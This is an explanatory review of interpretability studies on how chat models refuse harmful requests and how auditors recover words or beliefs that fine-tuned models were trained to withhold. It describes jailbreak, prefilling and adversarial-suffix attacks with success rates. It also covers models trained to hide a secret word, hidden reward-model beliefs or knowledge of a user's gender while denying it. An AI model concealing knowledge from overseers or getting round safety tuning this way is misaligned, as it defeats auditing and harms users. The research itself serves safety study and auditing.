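A refusal replaces a whole answer rather than one word, so researchers follow the opening words of the reply, such as "I", "sorry" and "cannot" for a refusal or "Sure" and "Here" for an answer. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, used this approach to describe how open chat models refuse. In their account, the early layers separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. In the middle layers, harmful requests produce words with a negative emotional tone and ordinary requests produce positive ones. The last layers turn these words into the start of a refusal or an answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the early separation to pretraining and the emotional words to safety tuning.

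### Early layers separate harmful requests from ordinary ones

For each layer, Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of simple classifier to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, using the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. One was a linear support vector machine, which divides two groups with a flat boundary, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. The harmful requests came from three public benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. The models studied belonged to five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) and had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

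The classifiers did little better than guessing on the embeddings, before any layer had run. Their accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. They did about equally well on base models and chat models, so safety tuning can't be what makes the two kinds of request distinguishable.

It is less clear what the classifiers detected. In the chat format, every prompt ends with the same marker, so the embedding at that position is identical for all requests and no classifier could do better than chance on it. The first layer's attention then brings in information from the request. From there, a classifier could do well just by detecting words such as "bomb" or "steal", or by telling the writing in the benchmarks from that of GPT-4 and Claude. When Zhou and colleagues ran a control with shuffled ordinary prompts, accuracy was near chance for most models. This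 makes memorization unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the classifiers relied on differences in topic or style.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of mixed sources by taking harmful prompts from one collection. They trained linear readouts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 28-layer model that Rana had tested, to sort the prompts into ten overlapping categories, such as violence, privacy and illegal weapons. They scored each readout by how often it ranked a prompt that belonged to a category above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect readout 1. The average was 0.90 after the first layer and rose only to 0.94 at layer 22, the best layer in a separate validation test. Fairly detailed information about the topic is therefore present at the end of the prompt after one layer, and the early classifiers in the 2024 study may have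 needed nothing more.

Zhou and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety tuning. Within a few layers, their classifiers could distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and ordinary requests with high accuracy. They concluded that jailbreaks are unlikely to deceive the early layers. But many jailbreaks have an unusual form, such as a string of near-nonsense at the end or a story with several levels wrapped around the request. A classifier can recognize such prompts by their form, so its success doesn't show that the model represents them as harmful.

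### Emotional words in the middle layers

The logit lens gave meaningless tokens in the early layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer model. From about layer 16 to layer 24, the top tokens had an emotional tone that depended on whether the request was harmful. Ordinary requests on many topics produced similar tokens. In the remaining layers, the usual first words of a reply replaced these emotional tokens.

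Words like these would rarely be the first word of a reply. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. When the logit lens was applied to harmful requests, "cannot" was a common top token in earlier layers and "I" in later ones, though in a refusal "I" comes before "cannot". In both studies, the middle layers apparently contain information about what kind of reply is coming, and the last layers determine its first word. If so, a negative word at layer 20 was probably never likely to be the next token, and the later layers aren't suppressing it when it disappears.

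Zhou and colleagues chose the emotional labels using their own judgment. They could not assign a tone to some tokens, so they drew on experience to mark these as likely refusal openings. "Emotion" here describes the words on the list, not feelings in the model.

In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the middle layers gave much the same tokens for harmful and ordinary requests, including "answer" and "quelle". Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that safety tuning creates the emotional stage. But the chat model received its requests in the official chat format, while the base model saw only the request and a line break, which on a web page could be followed by almost anything, including another question. *Base LLMs refuse too* reported that base models refused nearly half of harmful requests, so a base model might also show the negative words if the prompt presented it as an assistant.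 A fairer comparison would give both models the same conversational format.

### Top-K Intermediate Consistency

To put a number on how alike the middle-layer readings are, Zhou and colleagues defined a measure called Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each request *d* in a set of *N*, let *G* be the *K* tokens that the lens ranks highest at layer ℓ. Count the requests for which a token *t* is in that list:

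$$f_\ell(t) = \sum_{d} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in G_\ell^{d}\big]$$

Then take the *K* tokens with the highest counts, a set called *T*, and average their shares of the requests:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_\ell} \frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}$$

In an invented example with four harmful requests and *K* = 2, the two top tokens at some layer are "illegal" and "harm" for the first and third requests, "illegal" and "sorry" for the second, and "danger" and "harm" for the fourth. "Illegal" and "harm" each appear for three of the four requests, so the consistency is (3/4 + 3/4)/2, or 0.75. It would be 1 if all four requests had the same two tokens, and 0.25 if no token appeared twice.

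The formula has no term for emotion, so the layer would also score 1 if the lens returned "the" and a comma for every request. A high score means only that the readings match across requests, and someone still has to look at the tokens to see what they have in common.

Zhou and colleagues set *K* to 5 and averaged the measure over eight middle layers, using plain harmful requests. They then had GPT-4 judge how often each model complied with the plain requests and with jailbreaks:

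| Model | Average consistency | Complied with plain harmful requests | Complied with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.81 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.66 | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.48 | 7% | 68% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.41 | 39% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13b-v1.5 | 0.36 | 5% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 0.25 | 11% | 65% |

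The correlation between consistency and compliance was −0.516 for plain harmful requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks. Models with more uniform middle layers therefore tended to comply less often.

With only seven models, a correlation coefficient has to be larger than about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the result for plain requests could easily be chance. The result for jailbreaks is significant, but it mostly reflects a gap between two groups. Meta's three Llama chat models all have consistency above 0.5 and almost never complied with a jailbreak, while the four Mistral and Vicuna models all have consistency below 0.5 and complied about half the time or more. Within the group of four, the relationship disappears. Vicuna-7b has the lowest consistency of all seven models, yet it complied with fewer jailbreaks than either Mistral model. Any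 other difference between Meta's safety tuning and the other developers' could explain the correlation equally well.

The readings under jailbreaks fit the account better. In Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1, the middle layers gave a mix of positive and negative words, while in Vicuna-7b, positive words and openings such as "Sure" and "Step" predominated. When a weak jailbreak failed against a model with stronger safety tuning, it disturbed the middle layers only slightly, and refusal words ranked highest again in later layers.

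Zhou and colleagues also replaced a harmful request's vector at one of the later middle layers with the vector from an ordinary request, which made all seven models more likely to comply. Information at that depth evidently affects whether a model refuses. But the substituted vector carried everything the model had computed about the ordinary request by then, so the experiment can't show that emotional tone caused the change.

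### When "sorry" and "cannot" take first place

Howard and colleagues followed particular refusal words through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 17 refusals that the model had written when it always chose its most likely token, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I". With the saved text in place, they applied the logit lens at the position of "sorry", the third token, and at the position of the seventh, which was "cannot", "can" (from "can't") or "don" (from "don't"). These are the numbers of refusals in which each word ranked first:

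| Layer | "Sorry" | "Cannot", "can" or "don" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Last | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

"Sorry" first reached the top rank at layer 22 or 23 in every case. The timing of the seventh token varied more. In nine of the ten cases that Howard and colleagues plotted individually, it first reached the top rank between layers 19 and 27.

Howard and colleagues say that their result "does not identify a causal refusal decision point", so it does not show that Qwen decides to refuse at about layer 22. By the time the model predicts "sorry", it has already written "I'm", and few other words are likely to follow that in reply to a harmful request. The lens therefore shows the continuation of a refusal that has already begun.

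Qwen's ordinary answers also become visible at about layer 22. In Rana's tests of word bans on the same model, the probability of a correct answer such as "Paris" stayed near zero through layer 21 even when nothing discouraged it. So "sorry" appears late under the logit lens, as this model's words typically do, and its timing doesn't suggest anything particular to refusals.

A refusal can be detected before the reply starts. A linear readout of the residual stream at the prompt's last token predicted almost perfectly whether the most likely reply would be a refusal. It scored between 0.992 and 0.996, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, in all seven models that Howard and colleagues tested. They describe the refusal as preceding its wording, which is true of positions in the text. The result isn't evidence about which comes first across the layers, because the readout they chose for Qwen2.5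 also used layer 22.

Refusals are less uniform when the model doesn't always choose its most likely token. Programs that run language models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which divides every logit before softmax. The ratio of two words' probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p(\text{refusal word})}{p(\text{other word})} = e^{(z_{\text{refusal}} - z_{\text{other}})/T}$$

If the refusal word's logit is 4 higher than another word's, the refusal word is about 55 times as likely at temperature 1 but only about 7 times as likely at temperature 2. Changing the temperature changes nothing inside the network, so every lens reading at that position stays the same.

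At a temperature of 2, 43% of Qwen's replies to requests it would normally refuse departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any refusal phrase on the researchers' list, and the rest used a different phrase. Most of the replies were still refusals. Across the seven models, about 92% of the original refusals were still refusals at this temperature. Some of the reworded refusals opened with phrases such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice", which a plot that tracks only "sorry" would miss.

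### Why safety tuning changes the first tokens most

In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared safety-tuned models with their base versions at each position of the reply and found that most of the change was in the first few tokens, a pattern they called shallow alignment. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues show the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. On harmful requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens.

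Simple arithmetic can explain much of this. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability *p* of each token in an example reply by lowering −log *p*. The slope of that loss with respect to the token's own logit *z* is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Training pushes up the target token's logit more strongly when the model gives that token a lower probability. Suppose a base model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request. The push on its logit is then 0.98. Once "I'm sorry, but I" is in the text, even a base model might give "cannot" a probability of 0.9, since apologies usually continue that way, and the push shrinks to 0.1. Training therefore mostly has to teach the model to start a refusal, because the base model can already finish one.

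If every reply to a harmful request in the training data opens with a refusal, the model is never trained to stop partway through a harmful answer. It will therefore probably behave much like its base version at the tenth token of an answer that began "Sure, here is how".

Bach and colleagues explain the pattern differently, arguing that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything after them, while signals from later tokens weaken as they pass through longer contexts. This could contribute, but the loss weights every position equally, and the pattern would appear even without this weakening because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict.

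The words that gain most from tuning support the simpler explanation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and fed its replies to both that model and its base version. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference in probability over all prompts *x* and positions *t*:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big]$$

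Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the reply before position *t*. The ten tokens with the largest increases were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Several are pieces of "I'm sorry, but I cannot". A comma isn't a safety word elsewhere, so a list like this describes the wording of one model's refusals more than a general vocabulary for caution.

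Wang and colleagues then changed the logits of the top 50 such tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, their name for the base version. Adding 5 to each logit cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35%. Adding 5 multiplies a token's probability relative to the unchanged tokens by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, so it isn't surprising that boosting words like "I" and "cannot" produced refusals. Preventing the model from using the top 50 tokens raised the success rate only to 41.5%. Most of the requests still failed, so the model must often have used other words to avoid a harmful answer.

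Both changes act on the scores after the last layer, so they show how much the first words can influence the rest of the reply, but not which layers normally make those words more likely. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. As the model became less safe, the average probability it gave these tokens on harmful requests fell.

### Later positions stay closer to the base model

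Late in a reply, a tuned model's next-word predictions may differ little from those of its base version. In a refusal, this may be because the preceding text makes the next word obvious. If someone has forced the reply to begin as a harmful answer, a small difference means that the tuned model continues the answer much as the base model would. Attackers rely on this in prefilling, in which they write the first words of the reply themselves.

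Bach and colleagues studied replies that started this way. At each position they counted base-favored tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. There were about 45 in the first few positions of a harmful context and 30 in a harmless one. From the fifteenth position on, there were about 35 and 25. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so when tuning makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely. A high count at the start therefore partly reflects how much tuning changed the probabilities there. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama-3.1 with the instruct version of Llama-3, so some of the differences may have come from the change of version.

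The most common base-favored tokens were brackets, line breaks, quotation marks and the end-of-text marker. Almost none of the tokens on the list were harmful in themselves, so the base model's preferences at later positions are evidently not mostly dangerous words that tuning missed.

These preferences still affected safety in one test. Whenever the base model gave a token a higher logit than the tuned model did, Bach and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the difference from the tuned model's logit. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of the reply, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 47.5% of the time without this correction and 0.2% with it. Most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two points. The correction penalized harmful words as well as punctuation wherever the base model preferred them, so the result doesn't show that the formatting tokens were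 responsible.

This limits what a lens reading at the start of a reply can show about safety. A wide lead for "Sorry" at the first word doesn't show what the same model would do ten words into a harmful answer. Testing that requires a separate reading at the later position, with the harmful beginning already in place.

### Refusals that don't begin with a refusal

To address shallow alignment, Yeo and colleagues trained models to work out what a request is really for before responding. They started with 100 harmful requests from a public dataset, each disguised to look innocent. A DeepSeek model wrote a short passage inferring the hidden intention behind each request, followed by a safe reply. They added five times as many harmless requests with similar passages, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The trained models always open with a passage about the user's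 intention.

Before this training, the most frequent logit-lens token in Llama for harmless requests was "Here", whereas harmful ones produced "cannot" and "I". This difference faded after training, and words such as "first", "the" and "to" appeared for both kinds of request, since they begin phrases like "First, I need to".

The model still refused. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until it succeeds worked on 88% of requests before the training and 19% afterwards. The success rate of prefilling fell from 41% to 3%. Qwen improved too, but a third attack, which adds an optimized string of tokens to the request, still succeeded against it 49% of the time.

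Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separated in the residual stream of Llama's layers 9 to 14, but the difference no longer took the form of competing first words. The direction in the residual stream that researchers use to switch refusal off had become less effective. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the model signals later in the response whether a request is harmful.

A model can therefore be safe without a clear contrast between "I" and "Here" at the first position. To measure refusal in such a model, a researcher would need to apply the lens just after the passage about intentions, where the reply proper begins. That reading wouldn't be equivalent to one at the first position, because the text may already state that the user wants something harmful, and attention can carry that statement straight to the new position. In that case, the lens would show how the model responds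 to its own written conclusion, which it would have computed over many earlier tokens.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, raise the same difficulty without special safety training. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on long reasoning texts. Most of the DeepSeek models' replies to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal.

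Yang and colleagues sorted the replies by outcome and used the logit lens to follow the ranks of "I", "Sorry", "Okay" and "Alright" at the first position. The pattern was the same whether the model eventually refused or gave harmful instructions. In the deep layers, the affirmative words rose towards the top and the refusal words fell. These were the top tokens in the last three of 32 layers:

| Rank | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 |
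|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "okay" (0.31) | "Okay" (0.64) | "Okay" (0.55) |
| 2 | "Okay" (0.31) | "Alright" (0.21) | "Alright" (0.45) |
| 3 | "Alright" (0.11) | "okay" (0.09) | "I" (0.00) |

A plot of "Sorry" in these models would look like late suppression, except that the declining word belongs to a refusal. The plot would be useless for predicting what the model does, because the same decline comes before both outcomes. Rank is also misleading in the last column, where "I" is third with a probability that rounds to zero.

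Yang and colleagues attribute the affirmative words to the way these models begin their reasoning. That seems right, since "Okay" at the start of several paragraphs of reasoning is probably closer to filler than to agreement. The later layers may not have suppressed the refusal words, because Yang and colleagues tracked only the words' ranks.

An opening "Okay" doesn't reveal whether a reasoning model will refuse, but replacing that word can change the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the first token to be "Safety", the rate of unsafe replies on one benchmark fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The full sentence "Let's think about safety first" did slightly worse, at 24.6% and 10.5%.

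The researchers measured refusal in the residual stream and linked unsafe replies to a sharp drop in this measure at the first generated token. The ordinary chat models built on the same base models didn't show this drop on harmful requests. But one of the reasoning models also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests, so part of the drop may just accompany the start of reasoning.

### Learning to refuse an answer the model can give

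Most safety tuning trains a model on the refusal it should write but not on the answer it should withhold. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models on both in *Mark, Don't Erase*, which lets researchers separate a model's tendency to refuse from its knowledge of the answer. They worked with biology, where harmless and dangerous questions share much of their vocabulary.

The researchers first continued the pretraining of several instruct models on biology texts, putting a special token in front of each sentence that an automatic score rated as hazardous, about 40% of the text. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions in two versions, one with the token directly before the reply and one without it. The models learned to give the hazardous answer when the token was present and to refuse when it was absent, as it is in normal use.

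The study's largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, originally answered 79.2% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. After training, without the token, this fell to 17.9%, while its average on general questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A comparison model that had learned only the refusals answered just 1.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, but its general score dropped to 47.9%. It had become far too cautious, refusing 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the model with both kinds of training.

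Lee and colleagues suggest that a model refuses more precisely when it can represent the answer it would otherwise give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100% and left the refusal examples unchanged. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge, measured with the token present, also confined their refusals better to hazardous questions. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.54 over 24 training runs.

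In these models, the same weights can produce either a refusal or a hazardous answer to the same question, depending on one token just before the reply. High scores for "I" and "cannot" at the first position therefore don't show that the model lacks the answer. They also don't show whether words from that answer are still detectable in earlier layers, so an experimenter would have to track those words separately from the refusal words.

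## Recovering a word the model has been trained to withhold: studies from 2024 to 2026

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that harmful content can remain readable in a safety-tuned model's earlier layers even when its reply is safe. But methods for recovering withheld words are hard to score after ordinary safety tuning, because nobody has a list of the exact words the model is withholding. Researchers have since made scoring easier by training models to keep one harmless secret, such as the word "smile".

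### How a Taboo model learns its secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google chat model with 42 layers, to host a guessing game based on Taboo. Each copy had a different secret word, a common English noun one token long. Each copy learned to give hints about its word and reject wrong guesses without ever saying it.

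The secret word appears neither in the training data nor in the prompt when the finished model plays, so a suppressor head has no earlier copy of it to attend to. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations, in which the user asks for hints or guesses wrongly for three to five turns. The model has to infer the word during training, because clues about faces, photographs and good moods are easier to predict once it has inferred "smile".

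Although no training example contains the word, ordinary fine-tuning still pushes against it. At each position, the loss is −log *p* for the token that comes next in the example. Its slope with respect to the logit of any other token *v* is that token's own probability:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{\text{target}})}{\partial z_v} = p_v \qquad (v \neq \text{target})$$

Suppose a hint begins "When you are happy, your face shows a" and continues with "curve". If the model gives "smile" a probability of 0.6 where "curve" appears, training pushes the logit for "smile" down with a strength of 0.6. It barely changes the logit for the French word "sourire", which has a probability of perhaps 0.001. Training therefore discourages one token in the places where the model would otherwise have produced it, while training on the hints still rewards encoding the word.

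### Averaging the lens over a whole reply

While the "smile" model wrote its hints, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability at some positions, mainly in layers 30 to 37. The peaks often came at easily predicted tokens, such as an apostrophe, "a" or "the".

To turn this observation into a guess, Cywiński and colleagues averaged each vocabulary token's lens probability at layer 32 over all *T* positions of a reply:

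$$s(v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{32,t}(v)$$

Because the model never outputs the secret word, the researchers removed every token that appeared in the reply and ranked the rest by average probability. This average can rank a word that is slightly likely at every position above one that is very likely at only a few. If the secret word has a probability of 0.5 at four of 50 positions and near zero elsewhere, its average is 0.04, so a filler word with a probability of 0.05 at every position would rank above it. The researchers therefore recorded the five highest-ranked tokens as well as the first.

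They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large fixed list. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers took the features with the highest average activation from the roughly 16,000 at layer 32 and matched them to words.

Each of the 20 models answered ten prompts. This table shows three ways of scoring the guesses, as percentages:

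| Method | Right for at least one of a model's ten replies | Most frequent guess right | Right, over all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forcing the reply to begin as a confession, before any play | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, after three rounds of play | 70 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Second model guessing from the hints | 95 | 80 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, first token | 35 | 25 | 16.5 |
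| Autoencoder, first feature | 35 | 10 | 12 |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75 | 20 | 35 |
| Autoencoder, top five features | 55 | 10 | 35 |

The 75% for the logit lens means that for 15 of the 20 models, the secret was among the top five tokens for at least one reply. With five tokens for each of ten replies, the lens had up to 50 different guesses per model, while the second model had only ten. With one guess per reply, the lens found the secret at least once for 35% of the models, compared with 95% for the second model.

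Allowing five tokens also lowered the lens's score in the middle column from 25% to 20%. Some common words probably made the top five in more replies than the secret word did. An auditor who doesn't know the secret word would have to pick it out from those words.

### The hints give the word away

The second model, Gemma 3 12B, received only the text of the hints, not the Taboo model's activations. It still named the right word for more than half of the replies, so the hints often contain enough information to identify the secret word.

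This is expected in a game meant to make a word guessable, but it limits what the lens result can show, because a word that a reader can work out from the output is not really hidden. There are also two possible explanations for why "smile" is readable at layer 32. Training may have stored the word in the model, or the model may represent it because it has read several clues about smiling, as any capable model would. Distinguishing between them requires applying the lens to a model that sees the same clues but never had the Taboo training.

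Cywiński and colleagues don't consider the second model a general solution, because a model that conceals a harmful objective is unlikely to give hints about it. That seems right, and for the same reason, lens results from the game may not carry over to such a model.

### The October 2025 comparison

A follow-up in October included the missing control. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained new Taboo models on the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as an auditor. It read one prompt and reply, sometimes with extra information from the Taboo model's middle layers, and made one guess. In the control, the extra information came from the original chat model, before it had learned any secret. These are the percentages of correct guesses when the prompt asked for a hint:

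| Extra information for the auditor | Taken from the Taboo model | Taken from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Top logit-lens tokens | 84.0 | 19.4 |
| Tokens whose embeddings best match the activations | 85.1 | 29.9 |
| Tokens for the autoencoder's features | 84.7 | 8.9 |
| Written descriptions of those features | 62.4 | 19.0 |

The lens doubled the auditor's success when applied to the Taboo model and halved it when applied to the original model. If the hints alone had made the word readable, the original model's readings should have helped too. So the training evidently put something in the middle layers that the hints alone don't, at least for these three words.

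The models' training data also affects how well recovery methods work. In an earlier draft, the Taboo models were trained only on material related to the secret, which, according to the follow-up, made methods based on internal readings "unrealistically effective". The revised models were trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related text. The training data for the 20 models from May was not diluted in this way, so their lens scores may also be inflated.

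*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning a model on one narrow topic leaves a bias towards that topic even when the model reads unrelated text. The test cases included Taboo models, which are trained to withhold a secret word in a guessing game. A description of what training had changed could earn the top mark of 5 only if it identified both the game and the word.

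When the auditor demanded the secret outright, every method in the follow-up almost always failed on the Taboo models. The auditor succeeded 1.1% of the time from the reply alone and 4.1% with logit-lens tokens. The best method, which had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, reached 7.2%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a demand without using the secret, so the word is present internally in only a fraction of the replies.

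In refusals generally, if a model can detect that it should refuse before it computes the answer, the withheld words may never become active, so their absence from a lens reading doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. When the models trained to withhold a word are prompted for hints, the same lens recovers the word.

Forcing the reply to begin as a confession also worked far less often than in May, succeeding 4.3% of the time. The new models' training included 150 examples of refusing demands for the word. The follow-up also reports that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English token, and that asking for the word in another language worked notably better. We would expect this from the gradient of the loss, since training pushes hardest on the token the model was most likely to say. It also means that a word can be strongly suppressed in the output but still readable in the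 middle layers, though the two results come from different prompts.

Results differed for other kinds of secret. One family of models learned to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When the auditor asked such a model directly about the user's gender, its accuracy from the reply alone was 50.5%, no better than chance. Logit-lens tokens raised this to 66.2% and feature descriptions to 87.0%, so the information was readable while the model was denying it. Another model followed encoded instructions. On its ordinary prompts, logit-lens tokens lowered the auditor's score from 23.7 to 18.5 out of 100, perhaps because a list of single tokens conveys a whole instruction poorly.

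### What changes in the model's output scores

A model may reveal something about its secret even in its scores for words it doesn't produce. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model's final logits with those of the model it came from, using ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the training. For a token *v* after some text *x*, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

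At each position, they list the *K* tokens whose logits rose most. Then they count how often each token makes the list:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in \text{top } K \text{ at position } t \text{ of text } n\big]$$

They suggest using 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and 100 tokens per list, so a token could be listed up to 30,000 times. The method ranks the differences within each position, so the ranking doesn't change if tuning has added the same amount to every logit there.

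A word's logit can rise while the word remains too unlikely to appear, so the comparison can detect changes that nobody would notice in the model's replies.

With the Taboo model for "smile", such a comparison might find related words more easily than the secret word itself, because it lists only tokens whose scores rose. Training on clues about smiling raises the scores of related words, while the loss lowers the score of "smile" wherever it was a strong candidate. On unrelated text, though, "smile" would rarely have been a strong candidate, and the training might have raised its score there.

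Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a less game-like secret. They used a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to act on 52 false beliefs about how reward models score replies during training, and then to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches the false belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The method also found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' activation-based technique at every tested mixture of narrow training data and ordinary text.

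These results don't show which layers changed, because Diff Mining uses only final logits. A change in an early or late layer could have produced the same differences. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the logit lens could replace the final logits in their formula. Doing this at every layer would come close to the paired comparison that the study of swear words made for a single word.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares the internal activations of Taboo models with those of the original model. The method sorts a model's activations into regions, each built around one activation that the model produced. In 19 of 21 Taboo models, it found regions that had no counterpart in the original model and whose decoded tokens were related to the secret word.

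Rumbelow already knew the secret word when judging whether the tokens were related to it, and hindsight can make such a match look better than it is. To someone who knew the secret was "smile", a token such as "selfies" would seem to reveal it, but the token could equally suggest "camera", "phone" or "vanity". The October study's test was harder and fairer because the auditor had to name the word without being told it.

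### Readable, used, or about to be said

A high lens score for an unspoken word can support three different claims: that a researcher can read the word in the activations, that later layers use it to compute something, or that it was a strong candidate for the next token and something stopped the model from producing it. Only the third describes one word replacing another, as when "cow" displaces a swear word.

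Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, contains experiments in which some of these claims hold and others do not. Most of these experiments use the Jacobian lens, which identifies words that a vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in languages such as Spanish. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often whether the model's task was to continue the passage, spot a sentence in another language, name the language or name an author who wrote in it. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the model's internal component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It therefore used the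 representation in only some of the tasks in which the lens could read it.

A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. The model could break lines of text at the right width, so it must have been tracking their length somehow, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when it was asked how many characters a line had. A model must surely represent a secret internally in order to act on it, as Cywiński and colleagues reason, but a lens may not be able to turn that representation into words.

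A word can also be essential to an answer without being a candidate for the next token. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Nothing has to suppress "spider" here, because the next token should be a number. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the middle layers, the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, replacing the unstated intermediate word changed the answer as intended 70% of the time.

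Another test inserted a vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model was reading a message asking whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model usually named the right concept when its reply reached the point of naming one, and it did not say "lightning" earlier. The vector made the word available for answering a suitable question without making it likely everywhere.

The October control supports the first claim well for the Taboo models, at least when they are giving hints. The second has behavioural evidence, since the models kept choosing their secret word when asked to hint at any word they liked. But the auditing results don't show that the representation at layer 32 produces the hints. Testing that would require removing or swapping it and checking whether the hints changed.

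The third claim is plausible for "smile". The logit lens approximates the next token, and the peaks often came after "a" or "the", where a noun could follow. The probability also faded before the output, as it would under late suppression. But the probability of "Berlin" faded similarly in Llama-2, although nothing discouraged it. The May plot has no matching curve from the original model, so it can't rule out an ordinary late decline.

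### Unspoken concepts before and after tuning

Gurnee and colleagues also asked a tuned model and its base version to think of an item from some category without revealing it yet. The item the tuned model later named was already at or near the top of the lens reading while the model was still processing the user's message, which typically wasn't the case for the base model. This test used only seven prompts, but the researchers found the same pattern with other kinds of unspoken content.

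One prompt described taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and included the words "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the tuned model's reading included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's included "pain", "now" and "feels". The two models gave similar replies to prompts like this, so the base model could evidently detect the danger too, but it tended to do so only when its own turn began. Tuning had moved this detection to an earlier position in the text, which is different from moving it to an earlier layer.

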